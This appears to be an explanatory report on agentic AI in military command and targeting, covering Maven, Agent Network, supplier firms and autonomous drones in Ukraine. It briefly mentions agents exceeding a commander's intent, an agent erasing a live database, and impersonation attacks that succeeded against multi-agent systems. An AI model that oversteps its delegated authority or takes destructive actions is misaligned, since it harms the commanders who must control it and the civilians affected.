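# Agentic military AI and the role of private firms in war

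## What is an agentic military AI system?

An agentic AI system is software that pursues an assigned goal over several steps, choosing its own sources, tools and actions. Armed forces have begun to buy such systems to search intelligence, plan operations and prepare attacks. They already own two older, related kinds of technology: software that advises commanders, and weapons that fire without a person approving each shot. Private companies build much of this technology, update it after delivery and help run it. This has led to disputes over whether people can supervise and test the systems, who answers for unlawful harm, how far a supplier may restrict its military customer, and whether the systems weaken strategic stability, a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or build up arms.

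"Military AI" is too broad a label to argue about usefully. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for judging each system separately, and treats software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, and weapons with some autonomy as different problems. Telling such systems apart first requires understanding the work they are used in.

### Command and control, and the targeting cycle

Command and control is the exercise of authority over forces. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes command, which sets the aim and the starting conditions, from control, which changes those conditions as events unfold. For example, a general exercises command by ordering a division to hold a river until Friday, and a staff officer exercises control by moving an artillery battery when the enemy turns up further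 north. These definitions do not specify whether a person or a machine performs either function, so they can describe a task passing from an officer to software before anyone has settled whether doctrine allows it.

Military writers often describe the work as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The American strategist John Boyd, who came up with the idea, held that the side that completes the loop faster gains the advantage, and much of the interest in using AI in headquarters comes from that belief. But as Richard and colleagues point out, the loop follows a single decision-maker and leaves out who authorises whom.

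Attacks follow a more specific sequence, the targeting cycle. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), condenses several published doctrines into four phases. Commanders set overall objectives, staffs identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces find the target and strike it, and analysts assess the result. In practice the phases overlap, and the process can return to an earlier phase. The strike comes only in the third phase, but the decision to use force can begin in any of the first three, so software that is not connected to a weapon can still play a large part in an attack.

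### Three kinds of system

A decision-support system gives a person information or options and takes no action itself. It may describe (flag a vehicle in a video), predict (forecast where a column is heading) or recommend (propose a target or a munition), and one product may do any or all of these. Such systems are old, but earlier versions ran on hand-written rules, while current ones use machine learning to merge many streams of data. Blanchard and Bruun find reported uses in identifying targets, striking them and assessing damage. They regard using AI to help set overall objectives as more an aspiration than a practice.

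An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines it in nearly the same words (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). International forums had no agreed definition as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but in September states agreed on the basic elements of one, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. None of these definitions requires AI. Some writers class the landmine as an autonomous weapon, and a US official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone 2023) expected that some future autonomous weapons would not contain AI either. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, and in this way carries out a general decision that people made beforehand.

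Agentic AI is harder to define, because agency comes in degrees. Richard and colleagues look for four abilities: the system runs without direct human intervention, responds to unforeseen changes, works toward an objective without instructions for reaching it, and exchanges messages and tasks with people and other software. In their generic design, a large AI model does the reasoning. This will often be a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A control program called the orchestrator passes the goal to the model, which proposes a first step, perhaps a database query. The orchestrator runs the query and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. This repeats until the goal is met or someone stops the process. The orchestrator can also assign parts of the job to further copies of the system,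 called subagents. A memory carries findings from one session, and one shift of operators, to the next. Because every output becomes an input, small variations add up, and two runs from the same starting point may produce different results.

In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, a commentary from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2025) object to bringing this freedom into a chain of command. They argue that software can exceed the commander's intent by doing something nobody programmed or anticipated, and they call this "insubordination by algorithm". The phrase fits only some cases, because insubordination means defying an order, and a commander who sets a broad goal may not have specified whether a given step was allowed.

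These categories overlap only partly. An agent may never fire a weapon. In June 2026 the Defense Department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department says the agents neither select nor strike targets. As long as that is true, Agent Network is decision support, though it is unusual in starting work without being asked. A landmine, by contrast, attacks people without planning, remembering or querying anything.

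### One request, four levels of authority

Delegated authority is a commander's advance permission for a system to take a class of actions without separate approval for each one. Forces can delegate a little authority or a lot. Suppose rockets are landing on a brigade, and its commander tells the staff to find and strike the launcher, a truck that moves after every salvo.

When software only displays data, people delegate no authority to it and make every decision themselves. The software shows drone video, radar tracks of the incoming rockets and the positions of friendly units on one map. An intelligence officer decides where to send a drone, an analyst decides that the long shape under the trees is the launcher, a targeting officer chooses artillery over aircraft, and the commander approves the attack minutes before the guns fire.

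A system that recommends takes over some of the searching and comparing. Image-recognition software marks the shape as a probable launcher, and another program ranks the weapons within reach. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes public demonstrations of a US targeting platform in which a user picks a target that AI has detected and compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. At the time of the attack, the analyst still confirms the target and the commander still approves the strike. But they are choosing from a list that would leave out a second launcher if the software failed to mark it.

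An agent receives the goal itself. That morning, the commander authorized it to query any intelligence database on the network and redirect surveillance drones, but not to fire. It searches intercepted radio traffic, finds that the last three salvos came from the same road, and moves two drones from a river crossing to watch it. When the truck appears, one subagent checks which munitions are available, another lists the buildings nearby, and the orchestrator drafts a strike order, which the commander accepts or rejects. The commander therefore still decides, at the last moment, whether to strike this particular truck. But no person decided to leave the river crossing unwatched, because the agent moved the drones under the general permission it had received hours earlier.

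At the furthest level, the system attacks within set limits. For example, a commander releases a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. The munition may strike rocket launchers for two hours inside a 10 km by 10 km square, but not within 500 metres of a village. Blanchard and Bruun list limits on target type, duration and area as the usual means of controlling such a weapon before its release. The commander sets these limits, and engineers decided, perhaps years earlier, what pattern of shape and heat counts as a launcher, but no person decides whether to attack a particular launcher.

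The four levels describe a system's authority, not its technical sophistication. The munition may contain nothing more advanced than a sensor and a stored profile, while the agent with its subagents has no permission to fire. Authority can also vary by function, so one agent can be free to move drones, required to ask before it jams a radio and barred from using weapons. A system's abilities don't determine its level either. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which the operator launches at the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them in the semi-autonomous class. A commander could move such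 a weapon to another level by order, without any change to its code.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses three terms for human control of these systems. A human "in the loop" must approve each action, a human "on the loop" can stop actions under way, and a human "out of the loop" can neither approve nor stop them. Outlook India notes that these are not agreed legal categories, and the control a person really has depends on the system's design, its deployment and whether there is time to intervene.

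They are not a rule of American policy either, although officials often speak as if they were. Horowitz, who oversaw the directive on autonomous weapons when he worked at the Pentagon, calls the requirement for a human in the loop a myth. Before the directive was revised in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already noted that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the department's policy, and that anyone proposing an autonomous weapon had to pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption.

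The launcher example shows why the vocabulary is too coarse. A human is in the loop at the first three levels, because the commander approves each strike. But the staff assemble the evidence themselves at the first level and read a conclusion at the third. Richard and colleagues explain the difference through decision rights, meaning who decides what. An agent that selects which sources to query acquires such rights, because its selection determines what information the commander can reason with. Suppose the draft order lists no civilians near the truck. The agent may have searched the drone video and found none, or it may never have opened the aid agency's report of a shelter 200 metres away. The commander's screen looks the same in both cases. Agents also change who talks to whom and who knows what in a headquarters, often without anyone deciding to make the change. Richard and colleagues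 infer all this from how agents work, and acknowledge that it has not been tested empirically.

If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the attack follows directly unless something prevents it. Blanchard and Bruun observe that the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. A final human approval is worth having for that reason, but an outsider who knows only that this step exists can't tell what the approver was able to see.

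Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* proposes that doctrine move from the three loop formulas to graded authority (advise, recommend, orchestrate). Authority would be set separately for each function, level of command and degree of consequence, and lethal or escalatory acts would require the most human judgment. Scale AI sells AI to national security customers, so it benefits from doctrine that makes room for AI. Still, its scheme describes the launcher case better than the three loops do, because it allows one level of authority for moving drones and another for firing.

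If software shapes an attack before a weapon is used, perhaps the rules for weapons should cover it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the revision count as an autonomous weapon any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is in a munition or in the software that directs one. This is consistent with the directive, which already defines autonomy by the human role rather than by hardware. CSIS also proposes a broader wording that would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. The narrower wording leaves out Agent Network as the department describes it, while the broader one could include almost any agent that handles intelligence and so subject a great deal of office software to a review meant for weapons. Just Security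 prefers to tighten the existing definitions.

### When everything is an agent

Suppliers have their own reasons for using the word "agent" loosely. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* compares how leading technology and consulting firms define an AI agent on seven features, including memory, planning and learning from feedback. Autonomy is the only feature they all require, and they disagree about what it means. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey describes a customer-service chatbot as a rudimentary agent.

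CSIS expects this confusion to damage procurement. If a tender asks for "agentic capabilities" without specifying operations, vendors can meet it with very different products, and the buyer may get little more than a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than it wanted. Testing also becomes harder, because no standard trial suits both a short script and a system that plans and acts across a network, and evaluators may not know which safety case or legal review applies. The Department of War itself uses the term this loosely. Its *Launch of Agent Designer* offers all three million of its personnel a tool for building "agents" that write after-action reports and turn images into memos, and the department uses the same word for the software that prepares targeting options in Agent Network.

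As a remedy CSIS wants every such system classified by six questions:

- where it sits in the flow of decisions
- what it may start by itself and what needs approval
- whether it works with people or with other agents
- who is responsible when it acts
- how earlier design choices shape its output
- which human routines it disrupts

The second question alone would distinguish a system that writes memos from an agent that redirects drones. CSIS documents the confusion over definitions well, but the harm it describes is a forecast that isn't based on any contract that went wrong. The remedy is still worth adopting on that evidence because it takes little effort.

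### Two lines of descent

Autonomous weapons developed from automatic defences. US engineers automated separate steps of an attack, such as tracking, identifying and prioritising targets and timing fire, until some weapons combined them all, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). SIPRI researchers date autonomous target acquisition to the 1970s, according to Defence Procurement International's *Autonomous Decision-Making*. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, and Aegis, which links a ship's radars to its missiles, can both engage incoming missiles automatically because a crew may have only seconds to react. An earlier version of the Defense Department's directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons such as these to protect crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, but not to select people as targets.

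Analysis software grew out of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where, according to CSIS, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch and some footage was never reviewed. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and computer vision that finds and labels objects in such footage became central to the project. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was its first director, later estimated that staff had been spending 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor. Maven later added language models and a tool for ordering strikes from the same screen. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven's software and a companion data platform with enabling strikes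 on more than 13,000 targets within weeks.

### The firms

Four kinds of firm supply these systems. Model developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the frontier models. Software integrators connect those models to military data and to the interfaces that staff use. Palantir does this for Maven, and the Defense Department names Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, in Agent Network. Weapon makers, including Anduril, AeroVironment and Lockheed Martin, build the drones and munitions. Cloud and communications suppliers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX with its Starlink satellites, provide the computing and connections that the other components need. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai say American classified networks are beginning to join models, cloud infrastructure and operational data into one lasting system, whereas earlier projects were separate.

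Several companies belong to more than one group. Anduril sells both drones and Lattice, software for directing drones. CSIS reports that SpaceX has also agreed to provide AI models on classified networks. In the launcher example, the draft order that reaches the commander could depend on one company's model, working inside a second company's software, in a third company's data centre, with video from a drone that a fourth company built and still updates.

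## How do AI agents work in command and targeting, and what has been fielded?

In a command agent, the orchestrator connects a frontier model to a memory and a set of tools. The model only produces text, so it can't open a database or move a drone by itself. The orchestrator therefore gives it a list of tools, with instructions for requesting each one, and checks that the agent has permission before running any of them. One tool may search an intelligence archive, another may calculate flight times, and another may send a drone to a new position. An agent's powers depend on this list as much as on the model. If engineers remove the tool for moving drones, the same model can recommend a new position but can't send a drone there.

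The agent's memory holds the commander's instructions, a record of the steps taken so far, and earlier findings. The model can read only a limited amount at once, so search software picks out the stored passages that seem relevant. If the search misses an instruction, that instruction has no effect on the next step.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes how several agents could together support decision-making in Brazil's armed forces. A coordinating agent would assign tasks to specialised agents, each with access only to the data and tools its job requires. A person would have to approve any recommendation affecting a weapon before it took effect. This division of work limits the damage one faulty agent can do, but it requires agents to exchange messages, which an attacker can forge. Braga and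 colleagues cite tests in which attacks on groups of agents, including impersonation of one agent by another, succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time where safeguards were inadequate. They also cite evidence that agents become less reliable on longer tasks because they lose track of earlier information and their errors accumulate. They have not built a prototype, so the paper does not show how well the design would work.

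### From a satellite image to a list of options

This hypothetical example combines Braga and colleagues' design with functions that US officials have demonstrated. A naval headquarters must protect a convoy that will pass an enemy coast at noon and has told an agent to watch for threats. At 06:00 a satellite image arrives showing four vehicles beside the coastal road.

| Step | What the software does | What a staff officer used to decide |
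|---|---|---|
| Detect | Labels two vehicles as probable missile launchers and leaves two unmarked | Which objects deserve a closer look (image analyst) |
| Prioritise | Connects the launchers with the convoy and puts aside a report of a damaged bridge | What is urgent (watch officer) |
| Search | Requests radar records and intercepted radio traffic, but not last month's report on decoys | Which sources to consult, and when to stop (intelligence officer) |
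| Observe | Moves a drone from a harbour to the road | What to leave unwatched (officer in charge of surveillance) |
| Interpret | Concludes from the drone video that the vehicles are an anti-ship battery | What the evidence means, and how much doubt to report (senior analyst) |
| Draft options | Proposes an air strike, radar jamming or a later sailing time, but not a different route | Which options the commander should see (planners) |
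| Rank | Puts the air strike first because it is quickest | Whether speed, risk or cost matters most (chief of staff) |

The commander receives three options at 06:02 and still decides whether to attack. If the vehicles are inflatable decoys, the mistake occurs during the search, and every later step builds on it. Human staffs overlook reports too. Braga and colleagues want each recommendation to come with a record of its sources, which would help a commander check the reasoning. But a list of the sources the agent consulted doesn't show which others existed or which options it discarded.

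Officers can make some of these decisions in advance, for example by choosing the criteria for the ranking, such as time to target or fuel. A person then still decides what matters most, but does so once for many targets.

### The Maven Smart System

The Defense Department's Project Maven began with drone footage. Its main product, a software platform called the Maven Smart System, now performs several of these steps. Palantir supplies the platform's map, its connections to military data and the screens used to take a target through the stages leading to a strike. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, has handled production of the image-recognition models, and other companies supply the language models. The version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according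 to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites.

Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the platform at a Palantir conference in March 2026. According to the transcript in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, he said Project Maven began with the mistaken idea that good image recognition would be enough. In an exercise with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the software sent detections to a headquarters that worked from whiteboards and slides, and these old routines slowed the process. The current platform shows the whole sequence on one screen. An operator clicks on a detection to move it to a target board, where each column is a stage of decision. Software then recommends an aircraft or other weapon, and the platform handles the damage assessment after the strike. Stanley said staff previously needed eight or nine systems and hours of work to do this.

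In the corps' exercises of 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it includes no error rate. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without a loss of rigour, but its figures cover only speed and staffing, so they can't show whether targeting stayed as rigorous.

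In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer propose replacing the large American staff system, which they trace to Napoleon, with small staffs that rely on AI agents. They still want people to verify recommendations and take over if networks fail. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, and the Pentagon's AI office funded the study, so it mainly shows what a seller and a buyer of these systems hope for.

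According to CSIS, language models appear to let staff query Maven's data in ordinary language and let the software search thousands of detections for patterns over time. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can have it list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. It can produce a new list within minutes of receiving damage reports. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but CSIS gives no measurements to support either number.

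Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, also lists Maven Agent Studio, which provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. This is the part of Maven most like the command agent described above. The documentation shows that Palantir offers such assistants, but not which units use them in operations or what authority the assistants have.

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model in Maven, but the Defense Department began to replace it after a dispute over usage restrictions. In June 2026 Stanley confirmed under oath that xAI's Grok was in use in Project Maven, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). He also named Grok as one of four models that support critical operations on secret and top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted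 gas turbines*. The testimony quoted by Arab News does not establish the headline's claim that Grok was used in the strikes. Stanley said that Grok was in Maven as of June, two months after the April ceasefire, and credited the strikes to the platform as a whole. The government was also using his statement to defend the power supply of an xAI data centre against a lawsuit, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

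Palantir representatives told the defence publication Janes that, once an operator approves a target, parts of Maven can connect the sensor to the weapon automatically. In one of their examples, the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. Palantir's head of UK defence work added that a military can choose how far to automate targeting, within the law (Rozouvan 2026, *Special Report*). These are a vendor's statements, and they don't show that American forces used Maven this way in Iran. But software that passes firing data to a weapon is taking an action, so the label "decision-support system" doesn't fit every configuration of Maven.

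Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the geospatial agency, expected Maven to begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, according to an article on SoylentNews (2026). He said no people would take part in producing or distributing that product. This forecast doesn't establish that the service began on time.

The platform grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Many of them may not work on targeting, because Stanley says the platform now also serves logistics, force readiness and budgeting (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

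### What the 13,000 figure counts

In September 2026 Stanley said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. The number comes from official counts in April. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, lists "Targets Struck: 13,000+". Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). The figure therefore counts targets struck, not targets that software nominated or processed.

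Neither April document mentions Maven. The word "helped" comes from Harper's paraphrase of Stanley and could describe very different roles. Maven may have found a launcher nobody knew about, or an officer may have used its map to schedule a strike on an air base that planners had listed years before. According to Caine, about 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", meaning they appeared after aircraft had taken off. Quick detection and weapon matching would matter most for those. Planners had presumably chosen most of the other 9,000 in advance.

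Other figures from the war measure different things. Stanley said in a sworn statement that Maven enabled forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. CSIS counts more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, while Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes the same number as targets "processed". Tom's Hardware also reports, at second hand, Whitworth's claim that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate it could propose 13,000 targets in 13 hours, so there could have been far more nominations than strikes during the war.

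Officials have confirmed that Maven was used during the war, but how much it contributed is much less certain. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but DefenseScoop noted that he didn't identify the systems. None of these accounts gives the number of targets that AI found first, the number that people rejected, the time they spent on each or the share that the software had wrongly identified. A high rejection rate would suggest that reviewers were checking the targets carefully, while a rate near zero could mean either excellent software or careless approval. News organisations documented damage to civilian sites, and critics blamed reliance on AI, but it is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike on a school in Minab, the worst case that Klare describes.

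### The January strategy and Agent Network

Seven weeks before the war, on 9 January 2026, the defence secretary ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The strategy, from the Department of War (2026), set up seven "pace-setting projects":

- Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technology companies look for new ways to fight with AI and against it
- Agent Network, which develops AI agents for battle management and decision support
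- Ender's Foundry, which builds faster and better simulations
- Open Arsenal, which aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years
- Project Grant, which is meant to replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure"
- GenAI.mil, which gives commercial AI models to the department's three million personnel
- Enterprise Agents, which develops agents for office work

The strategy also rewards speed. Project leaders must show progress every month, and a system's future funding depends mainly on how much people use it and its effect on missions. Suppliers' newest models should reach users within 30 days of public release, so the model inside a command agent could change several times a year. The secretary listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".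 Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

The department launched Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the strategy's deadline for a first demonstration. Its AI office runs the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The announcement does not list Central Command, which fought the war in Iran, as a partner. Perez, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, writes that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that units will draw agents from a common network instead of building their own. Predictive targeting could mean forecasting either where a known launcher will move next or which people and places will become targets. The second would give the software much more influence over whom the armed forces attack.

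The Department of War promises that commanders will see options on their screens "within seconds" of a finding in the data. This doesn't include the time they need to check the options. The department's announcement promises rigorous testing during development and fielding but contains no test results.

The department also stated in June that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The January strategy had described the project as battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". "Kill chain" is a military term for the steps of the targeting cycle, and execution is the strike itself. The two statements are compatible if agents only assist people during execution, for instance by calculating which aircraft can arrive first. But the June assurance rules out only autonomous selection and strikes. The department could still say the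 same thing if an agent picked one target out of thousands of detections and waited for a commander's approval, or sent the strike order to an aircraft once the commander had approved it. The assurance also describes the system at its launch and does not commit the department to the same limits for later versions.

Technologists are divided on such agents. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argues that language models can do only a fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text they produce. He expects unreliable answers when a task needs more. An agent can partly avoid this limit by passing the calculation to ordinary software, as with the flight-time tool, but the model must still recognise when to do so. Illia Pashkov, a technology company founder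 who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had seen agents reduce weeks of analysts' work to an afternoon. He also pointed to a company whose agent had erased a live database, and warned against confident agents that run without logs or a responsible person.

Agents are also spreading outside Agent Network. A defence intelligence security official with no direct role in the project told Defense One that many offices were beginning to deploy agents and let staff build their own. The official considered tracking each agent's performance a major challenge, and Defense One reports that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Limited computing power may slow the expansion. Mazol said in September that the department can't use commercial data centres to train models on classified data, and that secure computing was among its biggest challenges. Agents that scan intelligence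 continuously would add to the demand for computing power.

### Programmes elsewhere

NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and US forces had already used the platform in 2022 to supply target coordinates to Ukraine. Janes understands from its conversations with Palantir that some European militaries are further ahead than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically. In Brazil, Braga and colleagues propose a more restrictive approach that would give agents the most freedom in administrative work, limit them to alerts and suggestions in tactical units, and rule out offensive action without a person's approval.

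Jensen and Strohmeyer treat China mainly as a threat to American headquarters. They expect it to attack decision networks with cyber operations, electronic warfare and long-range strikes, and argue that smaller staffs would be harder to disable. But a small staff that depends on AI agents also depends on the data links those agents use, and if an attack cuts the links, 20 people may have to do work that once occupied hundreds.

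Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day in Ukraine with unmanned systems, according to a CSIS analysis cited in the SoylentNews article, and data from the fighting feeds two AI platforms, Platform-GNS and Avtomat. The strike rate doesn't show that AI chose the targets. It is also close to the American average in Iran, which works out at about 340 a day. The two campaigns used very different weapons and hit very different kinds of target, but their similar rates are a reason not to treat a high number of strikes as proof of what targeting software contributed.

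## Which weapons and cyber systems already act without approval of each action?

The Defense Department describes Maven and Agent Network as systems that prepare attacks for a person to approve. Other systems are authorized to act without a person approving each action. Some defensive guns and missiles fire automatically at incoming threats, and some loitering munitions search an area for a type of target. In Ukraine, drones finish their attacks after losing contact with the pilot, and companies are trying to make groups of drones divide targets among themselves. Anthropic has accused a state-sponsored group of using an AI agent to do most of the work in a spying campaign.

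### Defences that fire automatically

Among these systems, guns and missiles that protect ships and bases have been firing without approval of each shot the longest. The crew decides when to switch on automatic fire, which directions the weapon may cover and what counts as a threat, usually based on speed, height and course. The weapon's radar measures each approaching object, and software determines which ones meet the criteria, which to shoot first and when to fire. The crew can stop the weapon, but automatic fire is used because attacks come with little warning, so they have only seconds to notice a mistake.

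Cheap attack drones are giving armies a similar reason to automate. Ukraine has built gun turrets that use computer vision to find and shoot down drones. Its air force says the turrets have made their first interceptions, including of some Russian jet-powered Geran-5 drones, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. That claim does not establish whether a soldier approves each burst of fire.

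### Munitions that search for a target

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that dates from the 1990s, attacks radars. Before launch, people choose the area, the flight time and the types of radar to look for. The Harpy circles until its receiver picks up a matching signal, then dives on the source. Its operators have no link for calling it back after launch. The danger to civilians is limited because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar.

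Cameras let a munition attack a wider range of targets, but it can also misidentify them, since an army truck and a delivery truck can look alike from a kilometre away. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples but doesn't understand the situation as an operator would. Another expert quoted there describes drones that search on their own if they lose contact with the operator who guided them to an area. He warns that a system error during a 200 km flight could make such a drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

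Russia has begun using this technology against cities. Rob Lee, a researcher at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, reports AI-equipped Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones over Kyiv, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). He also reports a significant number of recognition errors. According to Adevărul, a Ukrainian air-defence officer told reporters that the Geran-4 can recognise and track some targets, but that he couldn't easily judge how widely Russia uses AI. In late September a jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers. It isn't known whether the drone picked out the locomotive itself or flew to a point that planners had chosen.

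The same uncertainty applies to the Hornet, the best-known Ukrainian example. The American company Perennial Autonomy, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded and financed, makes this drone to attack supply convoys. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* relays the claim that the drone can identify targets automatically, but adds that outsiders can hardly verify what the AI does. The Hornet is an autonomous weapon system if it picks a truck by itself after losing contact, but a guided weapon if a pilot picks the truck and the software only steers into it.

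Claims of a "first autonomous attack" have often concerned loitering munitions. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that drones and munitions had hunted retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar a year earlier. The panel listed the Turkish-made Kargu-2 among these weapons and wrote that their users had programmed them to attack without a data link. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target or killed anyone in that fighting, though some newspapers concluded that a robot had killed people autonomously for the first time. The manufacturer maintained that an operator has to choose the target. Another loitering munition, the Harpy, had by then been in service for decades, so even a confirmed Kargu-2 attack might not have been the first.

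### From lock-on to impact

The most common small attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using goggles that show its camera's view. Last-stage guidance, which soldiers call last-mile or terminal guidance, is usually an add-on. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes one such add-on from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, a module that combines a camera with a small computer and costs $50 to $100.

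The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches for a target in a magnified part of the picture. When the pilot finds a truck, they put a cursor over it and flip a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the onboard computer takes over. This lock-on is the last point at which a person chooses the target.

One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a separate neural network keeps adjusting the truck's outline as it moves. The software follows the part of the image that the pilot marked and doesn't need to identify it as a truck, so it would also follow a bus if the pilot had marked one by mistake.

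A jammer or a hill may cut a drone's radio link as it dives toward its target. An ordinary FPV drone would probably crash or miss, but a guided one keeps going because its camera and computer need no outside signal. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian crew's attack on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka, where jammers had already defeated two ordinary drones. The crew sent a Bumblebee, a drone from a secretive venture that Schmidt leads, and locked it on to one side of the building. It lost contact during the dive, corrected its own course and speed, and exploded against the wall. A second drone filmed the hit, but the crew couldn't tell whether the strike had harmed any Russian soldiers. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* reports that Russian forces intercepted video of a Ukrainian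 drone that kept its lock after the signal failed.

The drone usually hits the vehicle or trench, but not always at its weakest point. Operators told CSIS that they expect it to land within a "reasonable" radius. With some systems, the pilot can nudge the drone toward thinner armour if the link still works.

A working link also lets the pilot call off the attack. When the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics tested its Underdog module on a car, the test pilot took back control just before impact each time and turned the drone away. A pilot could not do that in a real attack if jamming had cut the link. The first Underdog modules could lock on from 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000 metres, according to The New York Times. At 72 km/h, the longer range increases the flight time after lock-on from 20 seconds to 100. That gives an ambulance, for example, more time to pull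 up beside the target when the pilot may be unable to turn the drone away.

Last-stage guidance doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon system under the usual definition, since a person selects the target. The Russian Tyuvik drone works the same way. Its developers say it strikes by itself once operators have determined the target, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington.

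### Why jamming drove adoption

A jammer drowns out a drone's control signal with noise on the same frequencies. Russian units put portable jammers around valuable equipment, and CSIS gives their range as 200 to 300 metres. A pilot could therefore fly a drone several kilometres without trouble and lose control of it a few seconds before impact. A drone that locks onto its target from 400 metres away starts its dive before it reaches the jammed area and no longer needs the pilot once inside.

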